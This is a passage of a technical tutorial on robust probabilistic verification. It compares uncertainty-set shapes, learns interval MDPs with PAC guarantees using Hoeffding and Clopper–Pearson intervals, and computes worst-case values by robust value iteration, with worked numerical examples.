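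A *finite list* of models suits rival theories or a few distinct faults, such as a sensor mounted either correctly or backwards. For a fixed policy, the lower expectation is the lowest expected value under any model on the list. If the list contains $\hat p$ and a second distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the lower expectation is 0.72. The guarantee covers only the listed models and their mixtures.

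In *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, Grand-Clément (2026) considers multi-step problems in which nature chooses a model separately at each state. Adding every mixture of the listed models to the set leaves the worst case of a fixed stationary policy unchanged, but it can lower the best policy's guarantee, because a policy with memory can sometimes exploit the absence of the mixtures.

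### Outcomes the estimate calls impossible

Suppose the machine has run ten jobs, three degraded and seven successful. Based on the observed frequencies, the probability of failure is 0 and the expected value is 0.88. Any distribution with a positive failure probability has infinite KL divergence from this estimate, because the formula divides by the estimated failure probability, which is 0. A KL ball around the estimate therefore contains only distributions with failure probability 0, whatever its radius. A check of the claim "the machine never fails" would pass after only ten jobs.

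The table compares the sets at the sizes used above. These sizes are not equivalent, so the zero in the last column matters more than the small differences elsewhere.

| Set | Lower expectation, estimate (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | Upper probability of failure, estimate (0, 0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, 0.1 either side | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| L1 ball, radius 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Contamination, 10% | 0.702 | 0.10 |
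| KL ball, radius 0.05 | 0.674 | 0 |
| Likelihood set, radius 0.05 | 0.666 | 0.049 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.1 in steps | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Mean fixed at the estimate's mean | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The likelihood set includes distributions in which failure is possible, because the estimate is now the first argument of the divergence. Each distribution in the set must give positive probability to every observed outcome, but it can also give unseen outcomes a total probability of up to $1 - e^{-r}$.

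Ganguly and Křetínský give a more extreme example, a transition with five possible next states. The estimate gave a catastrophic state probability 0, and the expected value was 57.5. At a radius of 0.25, the worst distribution in the KL ball still gave the catastrophe probability 0, and the expected value fell to −3.4. The worst distribution in the total variation ball gave it probability 0.25, for a value of −217.5, and the worst in the Wasserstein ball gave it 0.40, for a value of −345. These figures show that the total variation and Wasserstein balls both reach the catastrophe, although they write that only the Wasserstein ball does.

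Total variation loses this advantage in much of the literature. Kuhn and colleagues report that most work uses a *restricted* total variation set, which admits only distributions that give probability 0 to every outcome that has probability 0 under the estimate. The restriction simplifies the mathematics but brings the problem back. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise restricts the likelihood set to the estimate's outcomes in one of its results. A reviewer therefore has to check the set's definition for a condition such as "absolutely continuous with respect to the reference", because the name of the shape doesn't show whether the set is restricted.

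For continuous quantities, such as temperature, neither order of the KL divergence gives a usable set around raw samples. A KL ball contains only distributions concentrated on the exact values observed, and a likelihood set contains only distributions that give each of those values positive probability. A smooth true distribution meets neither condition, so either set contains the truth with probability 0, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out for likelihood sets. Wasserstein balls avoid this because they include distributions that spread each sample's probability over nearby values.

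One repair is to give every listed outcome a small minimum probability, or floor, before drawing the KL ball. With $r = 0.05$, a failure probability estimated at 0.01 can rise to about 0.055 within the ball, and one estimated at 0.0001 can rise to about 0.013. The safety guarantee then depends heavily on the floor, so the choice of floor needs its own evidence. No shape in the catalogue covers an outcome missing from the list. If the modeller never considered that the machine might set fire to its neighbour, contamination will not add that outcome.

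### Scoring distributions instead of excluding them

Different sources of evidence may need sets of different shapes. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) allows sets from different families in one problem. The simplest way to combine sets is to keep only the distributions that belong to all of them. But if every distribution in one team's set has a failure probability below 0.05 and every distribution in another's has one above 0.08, no distribution belongs to both. A set also excludes a distribution just outside its boundary as completely as it excludes an absurd one.

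Dalrymple's more general definition of belief, which he proposed in 2026 together with the coin and die puzzle, replaces the edge with a score. A *belief functional* $B$ assigns each distribution $p$ a number, possibly infinite, that measures how badly $p$ conflicts with the belief. The one technical condition is lower semicontinuity: if distributions with scores of at most $c$ approach some limit, the limit also scores at most $c$. A credal set $\mathcal M$ is the special case

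$$B_{\mathcal M}(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \in \mathcal M,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To combine two beliefs, we add their scores. For two credal sets, the sum is 0 where both scores are 0 and infinite everywhere else, which is the intersection again. With graded scores, the minimum of the sum also measures how far the beliefs disagree. Suppose one team's estimate is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, another's is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and each team scores $p$ by its KL divergence from their estimate. The minimum is then about 0.027, reached at roughly 0.14, 0.25 and 0.61. If the teams based their estimates on the same tests, however, adding the scores counts that evidence twice, which cannot happen with an intersection. The support problem also remains: if one team's estimate gives failure probability 0, the sum rules out every distribution that allows failure, however confident the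 other team is.

Scores can still support a guarantee. Let $v$ be the smallest value of $E_p[f] + B(p)$ over all distributions. Then the true distribution $p^*$ satisfies

$$E_{p^*}[f] \ge v - B(p^*),$$

directly from the definition of a minimum. For a credal set, $v$ is the lower expectation, and the bound holds in full inside the set and says nothing outside it. With the KL score around the original estimate, $v$ is 0.7228. If the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their score is 0.0475, and the bound is about 0.675, slightly below the true expected value of 0.68. The bound thus weakens gradually as the truth moves away from the estimate. The price is that the modeller must decide how many units of value one unit of conflict is worth (here, one), and nobody can state a final number without some limit on $B(p^*)$. Choosing that limit amounts to choosing a set.

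### Probabilistic dependency graphs

Scoring every distribution over dozens of variables would be infeasible without some structure. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2020) builds the score from small parts, using a graph whose nodes are variables. Each arrow carries a conditional distribution for one variable given another, with a weight for the modeller's confidence in it. The arrows may contradict each other, unlike in a Bayesian network, which has to specify one consistent joint distribution. The two teams' estimates could enter as two arrows into the same variable.

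The score of a joint distribution $p$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Inc}(p) + \gamma\, \mathrm{IDef}(p).$$

The first, incompatibility, adds up the KL divergences between $p$ and the arrows' distributions, weighted by confidence. The second, information deficiency, measures how poorly the dependencies in $p$ match the pattern of arrows, and is weighted by $\gamma$. The graph's *inconsistency* is the lowest score of any distribution. According to *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022), adding an arrow or raising a confidence never lowers the inconsistency. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) shows that when $\gamma$ is small enough relative to the confidences, the score is strictly convex and exactly one distribution has the lowest score.

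Every such graph defines a belief functional, and combining two graphs adds their scores, so Dalrymple and Richardson agree on most of the mathematics. They differ over what the modeller should have to write. Richardson objected that choosing an arbitrary function on distributions is even harder than choosing a joint distribution, because there are far more choices and less guidance. Dalrymple replied that the difficulty depends on the language in which people write their beliefs, and that such languages should translate into functionals. He called dependency graphs the best language published so far, but noted that they have finitely many nodes, which makes them awkward for modelling something like a randomly disturbed temperature field.

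Richardson was not fully persuaded, because the translation discards information. A modeller can specify how often it rains and how often the machine fails in each kind of weather, or how often the machine fails and how often it had been raining when it did. Both descriptions can produce the same functional if their numbers and confidences match. But if the weather records later turn out to be faulty, only the graph shows which numbers came from them. This is a reason to keep the graph on file for a safety case, even if the verification software uses only the functional.

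## Learning the set from data with a statistical guarantee

A margin of 0.1 around an estimated probability needs a good reason behind it. If engineers can run the system or a faithful simulator of it many times, they can justify the margin statistically. The result is a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"), a bound that holds with at least a stated probability over the random data. The modeller no longer has to assume outright that the true model lies in the set, but still has to make assumptions about how the data were generated.

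### From counts to an interval MDP

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard way to learn an interval MDP:

1. Count how often the system took action $a$ in state $s$ (call this $n$) and how often it then moved to $s'$ (call this $k$).
2. Treat these as $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin whose bias is the unknown $P(s,a,s')$, and compute a *confidence interval* for the bias, using a method that captures the true value with probability at least $1-\gamma$.
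3. Set $\gamma = \delta/m$, where $\delta$ is the total permitted error and $m$ is the number of unknown transitions.
4. Conclude that the true MDP lies in the resulting interval MDP with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The conclusion follows from the *union bound*, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each of the $m$ intervals misses with probability at most $\delta/m$, so the probability that any of them misses is at most $\delta$. The bound holds even when the intervals are dependent, as they are here because the counts for the successors of one state and action always add up to $n$.

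For the second step, many authors use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval around the observed frequency $k/n$ with half-width

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 unknown transitions and $\delta = 0.05$, each interval may miss the true probability with probability at most 0.0005. If each state-action pair has 1,000 samples, the half-width is about 0.064, so an observed frequency of 0.30 gives the interval from 0.236 to 0.364.

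Because of the logarithm, the half-width grows slowly with the number of transitions and the confidence level. It would be 0.080 with 10,000 unknown transitions, and 0.094 with 100 transitions and $\delta$ cut from 0.05 to five in a million. Halving the width, however, takes four times the data. There is therefore little reason to use only 95% confidence in a safety case, since one data set in twenty may then produce a model that omits the truth.

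Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that some transitions need no interval. If an action has two possible successors, the interval for one determines the interval for the other. If a policy can keep moving within a group of states indefinitely, it can get from any of them to any other with certainty, so the exact probabilities inside the group do not affect the chance of eventually reaching a goal. Together with better intervals, these simplifications cut the number of samples by up to a factor of a hundred in their experiments.

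### Why the bound holds for any policy

The guarantee is about the model rather than any particular policy. If the interval MDP contains the true MDP, the worst-case value over the interval MDP is a lower bound on the true value for all policies simultaneously. A planner can therefore search all policies, choose the one with the highest worst-case value and report that value as a guarantee, even though the data used to learn the interval MDP also guided the search.

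When policies are tested directly, the best test score tends to overstate how well the chosen policy performs. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed half the time and each gets 100 test runs. The best score will be about 0.66, and an ordinary confidence interval around it does not account for the selection. Correcting for this requires dividing the permitted error probability among all 1,000 policies, whereas the interval MDP covers them with no further division.

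An action that nobody has tried gets the interval from 0 to 1 for each successor, so its worst case is as bad as the model allows and the planner tends to avoid it. When the true MDP lies outside the set, the planner's search for high guaranteed values can do harm, because it tends to choose policies that rely on an interval that is too favourable by chance.

### Which interval to use

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so the intervals it gives for yes-or-no outcomes are wider than necessary. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the largest probability under which a count of $k$ or fewer would still occur with probability at least $\gamma/2$, and its lower limit is the smallest probability under which a count of $k$ or more would. For a transition that never appeared in 1,000 samples, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^{1000}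 = 0.00025$, which gives about 0.008. Hoeffding's limit for the same data is 0.064, nearly eight times as high.

The table compares five methods at 1,000 samples. The four interval methods have a permitted error of 0.0005 per transition. The method in the last row has a permitted error of 0.0025 per state-action pair, because the 100 transitions belong to 20 pairs with five successors each.

| Method | Seen 0 times | Seen 10 times | Seen 500 times | Guaranteed coverage |
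|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.064 | 0 to 0.074 | 0.436 to 0.564 | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.008 | 0.0025 to 0.026 | 0.445 to 0.555 | yes |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.012 | 0.0035 to 0.028 | 0.445 to 0.555 | no, only on average |
| Wilson, corrected | 0 to 0.013 | 0.0032 to 0.029 | 0.445 to 0.555 | not for very rare transitions |
| L1 ball (Weissman) | 0 to 0.069 | 0 to 0.079 | 0.431 to 0.569 | yes |

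The *Wilson interval* approximates the binomial with a normal distribution. It reaches the stated confidence only on average over possible true values, but the union bound needs every interval to reach it. For this reason, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which learns how often a perception system misreads the state, uses Clopper–Pearson instead of Wilson, although this makes its safety filter more restrictive. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also lists Clopper–Pearson as an exact method to combine with a union bound.

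Meggendorfer and colleagues state that a continuity correction gives the Wilson interval full coverage, but their formula does not achieve this for very rare transitions. If a transition appears once in 1,000 samples, its corrected lower limit is about 0.000019. A transition with a true probability of 0.00001 appears at least once in about 1% of data sets, and the interval then excludes the true probability. This error rate is twenty times the permitted one. The error is harmless if the rare transition leads to a failure, because the model then overstates the danger, but if it leads to a rescue, the model overstates the system's safety.

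The L1 ball, which puts one margin on a whole distribution, gets its radius from Weissman's inequality. For $j$ successors and a permitted error of $\gamma$ per state-action pair, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^j-2}{\gamma}}.$$

For the five successors in the table this is 0.137, which lets nature move 0.069 of the probability in total. Five separate Hoeffding intervals let it move up to 0.129, by raising two probabilities and lowering two others. The L1 ball is therefore tighter when several common outcomes matter. If the danger is one outcome that never occurred in the data, Clopper–Pearson is much tighter, with an upper limit of 0.008 against 0.069 for the L1 ball. A modeller can also use both and split the permitted error between them.

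The choice of interval matters more as the number of steps grows. If a job has 20 steps and each step failed 10 times in 1,000 tests, the estimated probability that the whole job succeeds is 0.82, based on the observed frequencies. The guaranteed lower bound is 0.59 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and only 0.21 with Hoeffding intervals.

### Rare failures

Suppose a system has run $n$ times without failing. If its failure probability were $p$, the probability of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers need about three million failure-free trials. At one trial a minute, that takes almost six years. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

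Proving a single claim takes three million trials. Bounding one of 100 transitions in an interval MDP from above and below, with a permitted error probability of 0.0005, takes 8.3 million. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 trillion trials even for the single claim, which makes it impractical for rare failures.

Modeling a failure as a combination of component failures can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a system fails only when two components both fail. About 3,700 failure-free trials of each component are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that both failure probabilities are below 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur together is then below one in a million. Showing this directly would take about three million failure-free trials of the whole system, whereas the component tests take fewer than 7,500 in total but rely on an untested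 assumption of independence.

### Learning while planning

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) turned the procedure into a loop. Their program starts by giving every unknown transition probability a nearly uninformative interval, from 0.0001 to 0.9999. It then computes a robust policy and that policy's worst-case performance. If the result is unsatisfactory, the program collects more runs, updates the intervals and plans again. It explores with an *optimistic* policy, the one that would be best if the probabilities took their most favorable values within the intervals, because such a policy visits states that might turn out well. The user can stop at any time and take the current robust policy.

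The program can use Hoeffding intervals or *linearly updating intervals*, which combine a prior interval with the new counts and give the prior less weight when the two conflict. The experiments covered six environments, including aircraft collision avoidance and a betting game, with 100 repetitions each. Linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy in every environment. Policies planned with single estimated probabilities often performed worse than predicted, while the methods that used sets made conservative predictions, with some exceptions.

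In another test, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities of a 30-state chain partway through learning, which reversed the best action. With a cap on the weight of old data, linearly updating intervals were the only method that found the best policy both before and after the swap. However, nobody has shown that these intervals contain the true transition probabilities with a stated probability, and Meggendorfer and colleagues note that using them rules out a PAC guarantee.

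The Hoeffding version was meant to have a statistical guarantee, but the printed formula mistakenly divides the interval's half-width by the number of transitions. The proof requires dividing the error rate $\delta$ instead. With 100 transitions, 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the printed formula gives a half-width of 0.0004 instead of 0.064. If the true probability is 0.5, an interval that narrow would almost always miss it.

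### Transitions that share an unknown cause

Engineers often know how some of the probabilities are related, but learning a separate interval for each one doesn't use this knowledge. If the 100 transitions fall into ten groups of ten, and all transitions in a group have the same unknown probability, the modeller can pool the counts within each group. Each group then has 10,000 samples and a permitted error probability of 0.005, which reduces the half-width from 0.064 to 0.017. Learning the parts of a large system separately saves data in a similar way.

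Schnitzer and colleagues extend pooling to probabilities that are related but not equal. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. At each position, a message succeeds with probability $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights are known and depend on the position. An interval learned for the success probability at any position therefore restricts the pair $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. The region of pairs that satisfy all the restrictions contains the true pair with probability at least $1-\delta$.

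Suppose data from one position put $\theta_1$ between 0.88 and 0.92, and data from another put the average of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ between 0.78 and 0.82. At a third position, which the rover has never visited, the success probability is $0.25\,\theta_1 + 0.75\,\theta_2$. The standard method would give this probability the interval from 0 to 1. The two restrictions together put it between 0.71 and 0.79.

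The exact region is usually too hard to plan with, so they enlarge it in three ways that keep the guarantee. The most useful version computes the lowest and highest value of each transition probability over the region, as in the example, which gives an ordinary interval MDP. Another version needs less computation and first bounds each parameter separately. In the example this gives 0.70 to 0.80, because it leaves out the fact that a high $\theta_1$ goes with a low $\theta_2$.

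The experiments used 100,000 sampled runs per benchmark and a 99.9% confidence level to bound the performance of the truly optimal policy. For the smallest rover model, pooled intervals alone bounded the success probability between 0 and 0.797. The interval version of the new method narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515, in 115 seconds instead of 92. For the largest betting game, the bounds on expected winnings narrowed from 17.5 and 263 to 56.5 and 65.5. The method exceeded its two-hour limit on a model with 185,209 distinct expressions for transition probabilities, because it solves two linear programmes for each. The version that needs less computation sometimes gave much wider bounds than the pooled intervals, such as 16.6 and 5,422 instead of 38.4 and 49.3 in one benchmark.

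All of this depends on the assumed formulas. The region is empty if no pair of reliabilities satisfies every restriction, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ when the formulas are correct. An empty region is therefore evidence against the formulas, and the planner can fall back on the original intervals. A nonempty region is much weaker evidence for the formulas. Suppose a third cause, such as dust on the antenna, matters only at positions with little data. The intervals there are wide and will rarely conflict with the other restrictions, so the region may be narrow and still wrong.

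### Environments that differ from one another

The previous methods assume a single unknown MDP, but a delivery drone faces a different MDP each day because wind and visibility change the transition probabilities. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) treat each day's conditions as a draw from an unknown distribution over environments in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They compute a policy from one group of sampled environments and certify it on a second group.

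To build the certificate, the method first learns an interval MDP from test runs in each environment of the second group and computes a lower bound on the policy's performance there. It then takes the lowest of these bounds, $\tilde J$, and derives an upper limit on the *violation risk*, the probability that performance in a new environment falls below $\tilde J$.

The second layer is easiest to follow when the performance in each sampled environment is known exactly. If the violation risk of a threshold were more than $\varepsilon$, then $N$ sampled environments would all meet it with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For 300 environments and 99% confidence, this bounds the risk at about 1.5%. In practice, only lower bounds on performance are available, and these can be wrong. In the experiments each interval MDP was allowed an error probability of 0.0001, so the chance that at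 least one of 300 was wrong could be as high as 3%, more than the 1% permitted overall. The theorem handles this by allowing a few of the bounds to be invalid, which makes the risk bound somewhat higher.

For the drone, the policy was certified to complete its task with probability at least 0.71, with at most a 2.7% risk of falling below that in a new environment, at 99% confidence. In a test on 1,000 new environments, performance fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. Leaving the ten worst environments out of the certification can raise the certified performance, but raises the risk limit to 7.5%. Results were similar in the other five benchmarks. The experiments used corrected Wilson intervals, so the first layer may be slightly overconfident about very rare transitions.

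Together, the layers guarantee that the drone succeeds with probability at least 0.71 on at least 97.3% of days. This still permits many failed flights, and there is no guarantee for the remaining days. More test flights on the same days improve only the first layer. Limiting the violation risk to one in a thousand at 99% confidence would require sampling at least 4,600 days.

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in machine learning, where a model is applied to data from a source unlike those it was trained on. It assumes that a learner has several training sets, each from its own distribution, and infers a credal set from them. One method fits a distribution to each training set, surrounds each distribution with a contamination set and takes the convex hull of these sets. Another finds the highest probability that any fitted distribution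 gives each outcome, then rescales these values so that the largest is 1. In the paper's example with three outcomes, the highest values are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and rescaling gives upper limits of 0.5, 1 and 0.75 on the outcomes' probabilities.

A third method builds the set from observed frequencies, and its worked example shows that such a set can easily be too small. One training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other contains six 5s and two 6s. The method sets each number's lower probability to its smallest *positive* frequency across the two training sets, which gives 1/3 for 4, 1/3 for 5 and 1/4 for 6. The number 4 therefore gets a probability of at least 1/3, although it never appears in the second training set. The resulting set allows 5 a probability of at most 5/12, so it excludes the frequency distribution of the second training set, where 5 has a frequency of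 3/4.

Given a credal set that contains the new distribution, the theory bounds the error of a predictor fitted to new data. In the simplest case there are $|H|$ candidate predictors, one of which makes no errors. Classical theory then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted predictor's error rate is at most

$$\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The credal version replaces $|H|$, the number of candidates, with the number that make errors under at least one extreme point of the set, so the bound is never looser. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the classical bound is 0.0099. If only 50 candidates make such errors, the credal bound is 0.0069. If the predictor then has to work under a different member of the set, the bound grows by the set's diameter, which is the largest total variation distance between two members. A diameter of 0.1 adds 0.1 to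 the bound, far more than the 0.003 reduction.

Caprio and colleagues assume that the new distribution lies in the set and leave a statistical guarantee of this to future work. Four training sets are too few for a strong guarantee without further assumptions. If five sources are drawn in the same way, each is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. So even if all the rates are known exactly, the fifth source's rate is above the other four with probability 1/5 and outside their range with probability 2/5. The certified policies needed hundreds of environments for the same reason.

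### How the guarantees break

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage when the sample size is fixed in advance. Engineers who need a success probability above 0.9 may instead test in batches, recompute the interval after each one, and stop as soon as its lower limit passes 0.9. Each recomputation is another chance to miss the true value, so with ten equally spaced checks, ordinary 95% intervals for an average miss it at least once about 19% of the time.

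The guarantee disappears when the number of checks is unlimited. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that, for the standard intervals at small enough error levels, some true probabilities are certain to fall outside the intervals at some sample size. This happens because the observed frequency's largest deviations from the true probability shrink slightly more slowly than the intervals do. They found this flaw in six earlier works on learning MDPs, whose correctness proofs therefore fail. Even so, intervals as wide as Hoeffding's may have kept many of the published results right in practice.

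One fix is to divide the permitted error among the checks as well as the transitions. If engineers check every 1,000 samples and halve the permitted error each time, the half-width of a Hoeffding interval never falls below about 0.019, however long they test. If they instead make the permitted error at the $i$-th check proportional to $1/i^2$, it falls more slowly, and the half-width shrinks toward zero as testing continues.

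A better repair is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value $q$ for the unknown probability, at odds that would be fair if $q$ were true. At fair odds, the probability that the gambler ever multiplies the starting stake by $1/\delta$ (twenty, for $\delta = 0.05$) is at most $\delta$. The interval contains every $q$ against which the gambler has not yet won that much. Because the bound on winnings covers all future bets, engineers can check the interval after every sample and stop whenever they like. Using confidence sequences and a planner that updates its bounds during sampling, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method used.

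The rule of three assumes independent trials. If a test team replays 1,000 recorded scenarios 3,000 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, the three million trials count as only 1,000. If no trial fails, they support a failure rate below 0.3% rather than below one in a million.

In an MDP, each visit to a state counts as a fresh toss because the next state depends only on the current state and action. This fails if the state description leaves out something that affects the next state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the influence of an agent's actions on the data it observes as one difficulty of sequential decisions. If an operator runs a machine at full load only on cool days, and temperature is not part of the state, the learned failure probability will be too low for a policy that runs at full load all summer. More samples from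 the same operator will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

If a probability drifts, an interval learned from past data can exclude its current value. Suppose a component's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 halfway through 10,000 tests. The observed frequency will be about 0.03, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from roughly 0.024 to 0.037 at a permitted error of 0.0005. This interval excludes both the old value and the current one. Discarding old data helps after a change, but it leaves fewer samples, which widens the interval. To protect against the next change, the modeller has to widen the set by a limit on how fast the probabilities can move. The modeller can estimate that limit from past data but cannot guarantee that it will hold.

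Most of these methods assume that the modeller knows which transitions are possible and only needs to learn their probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues explain that without this knowledge, or a known minimum for every non-zero probability, no finite amount of data can give a general guarantee about whether a system ever reaches a state. For example, a thousand coin tosses that all land tails can't show whether heads is impossible or just rare, and the probability of eventually seeing heads is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

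Knowing a minimum probability for every possible successor solves the problem. If the minimum is 0.001, about 7,600 samples are enough to make the chance of missing a given successor less than 0.0005. But the minimum is itself a claim about rare events, and it is false if a catastrophe has probability 0.0001.

For a limited number of steps, the modeller can add a successor called "anything else" and give it the worst possible value. If nothing unlisted happened in 1,000 samples, the probability of "anything else" is at most 0.008 per step at the same permitted error. The probability that it happens at least once could be as much as 15% over 20 steps, and this bound approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. The modeller has to finish the list before the samples arrive. If the modeller writes it afterwards from whatever occurred, "anything else" will always have a count of zero. A system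 with a million equally likely successors would then pass the check after 1,000 samples, although the list would cover at most 0.1% of what can happen next.

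## Computing the worst case in a finite model

Once every transition has an interval, the remaining task is to find a policy's value under the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow. In a robust MDP, this is a game in which the agent picks an action, nature picks the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, and the next state is then sampled from those probabilities.

An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at another. Interval MDPs are rectangular because each state and action has its own intervals. Nature can then minimise at each state and action separately, so the minimisation moves inside the Bellman equation:

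$$\underline{V}(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \underline{V}(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ contains the distributions that the set allows for action $a$ in state $s$. *Robust value iteration* applies this equation repeatedly, as ordinary value iteration does with the original one. In the operator's problem, the worst-case failure probability at full load is always 0.05. Successive estimates of the working state's value are 10, 16 and 21.4, converging to 70, the value of always running at half load.

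The worst case can be computed over probabilities that stay fixed or over probabilities that may change at every step. For rectangular sets and discounted rewards, both versions have the same value, as Suilen and colleagues explain. The guarantee therefore also covers a component whose failure probability drifts, as long as that probability stays within the interval.

### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

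For intervals, nature's minimisation needs no optimisation software:

1. Give each next state its lower bound. The probability left over is the budget.
2. Sort the next states by their current values, lowest first.
3. Go down the list and raise each state to its upper bound for as long as the budget lasts. The state at which the budget runs out gets whatever remains, and the states after it keep their lower bounds.

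Suppose the machine from the earlier comparison of shapes has the intervals in the table. The lower bounds add up to 0.65, leaving 0.35 of probability to assign. Raising failure to its upper bound uses 0.15. Degraded operation could rise by 0.30, but only 0.20 is left, so it ends at 0.30 and success stays at 0.50. The lower expectation is $0.30 \times 0.6 + 0.50 \times 1 = 0.68$. Assigning the 0.35 to the highest-value outcomes first gives the best case, 0.89.

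| Outcome | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Degraded | 0.6 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Success | 1 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Expected value | | | 0.68 | 0.89 |

No other distribution in the set gives a lower expected value, because any different choice leaves some probability that could still be moved from a higher-valued outcome to a lower-valued one, which would reduce it. The method is fast because sorting even thousands of next states takes little time.

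Now add an earlier state in which the operator has to start the machine. A quick start leads to the running state with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and otherwise to failure. A careful start leads to the running state with a probability between 0.50 and 0.80, and otherwise to degraded operation. The sorting algorithm found a value of 0.68 for the running state. In the worst case, a quick start is worth $0.85 \times 0.68 = 0.578$ and a careful start is worth $0.50 \times 0.68 + 0.50 \times 0.6 = 0.64$. The maximin choice is the careful start, with a guarantee of 0.64.

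An optimist, who assumes the most favourable probabilities, would choose the quick start instead. With the running state valued at 0.89, a quick start is worth about 0.846 and a careful one 0.832.

After a careful start, nature shifts probability towards degraded operation because its worst case, 0.6, is lower than the running state's 0.68. If the running state's worst case were 0.5, nature would shift probability towards that state instead. A solver therefore has to sort the states again whenever their values change. In a model without loops, one pass from the last states back to the first is enough. With loops, the values depend on each other, so the solver has to repeat the pass until they converge.

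### Policy iteration and linear programming

*Robust policy iteration* computes the worst-case value of a whole policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Suppose the operator starts with permanent full load, which has a worst-case value of 52.6. Running at half load for one day and then returning to full load is worth $7 + 0.9 \times 52.6 = 54.3$, so the algorithm switches to permanent half load, which is worth 70. Running at full load for one day and then returning to half load would be worth 68.2, so the algorithm stops after evaluating two policies.

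Each round of policy iteration takes more computation than a round of value iteration, but policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds. Pérez and Marnix Suilen compared the two methods on robust MDPs built to measure how similar the states of an ordinary MDP are. With 10,000 states, value iteration needed 143 rounds and 5,298 seconds, while policy iteration needed about 8 rounds and 392 seconds. With 160,000 states, policy iteration ran out of memory and value iteration exceeded the two-hour limit. These uncertainty sets required a linear programme for every minimisation, which favours the method with fewer rounds. The advantage may well be smaller for intervals, where each minimisation requires only a sort.

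Ordinary MDPs have a third solution method, a single linear programme. It looks for the smallest values $v$ that satisfy

$$v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s')$$

for every state and action. Putting nature's minimum on the right-hand side breaks the method. Suppose nature can send the system to either of two states with values $x$ and $y$, and ignore rewards and discounting. The constraint becomes $v \ge \min(x, y)$. With $v = 1$, the pairs $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ both satisfy it, but their midpoint $(2, 2)$ does not. The set of solutions is therefore not convex, and linear programming doesn't apply.

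The difficulty disappears if the policy is fixed. The problem is then to find the largest values that stay below the right-hand side for *every* distribution nature could choose. Because all these constraints must hold at once, the solutions form a convex set, and duality, a standard technique, replaces the infinite list of constraints with a short one.

*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gives an exact linear programme for the full problem, with a finite sequence of policy-iteration steps written as its constraints. Its solutions give the robust optimal value and all optimal policies that depend only on the current state. For a fixed discount factor, the programme's size is polynomial in the size of the model.

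### Requirements that span several steps

Safety requirements, such as "bring the sample to the base without entering the crater", often concern the order of events. Engineers can write them in *temporal logic*, a formal language for saying that one event happens before or after another, or that something is always true. To check a requirement, they add a small tracker to the model. In this example, the tracker has four stages: no sample yet, carrying the sample, delivered, and failed. Each state of the combined model pairs a location with a stage, so 1,000 locations give at most 4,000 states. The requirement becomes reaching a state whose stage is "delivered".

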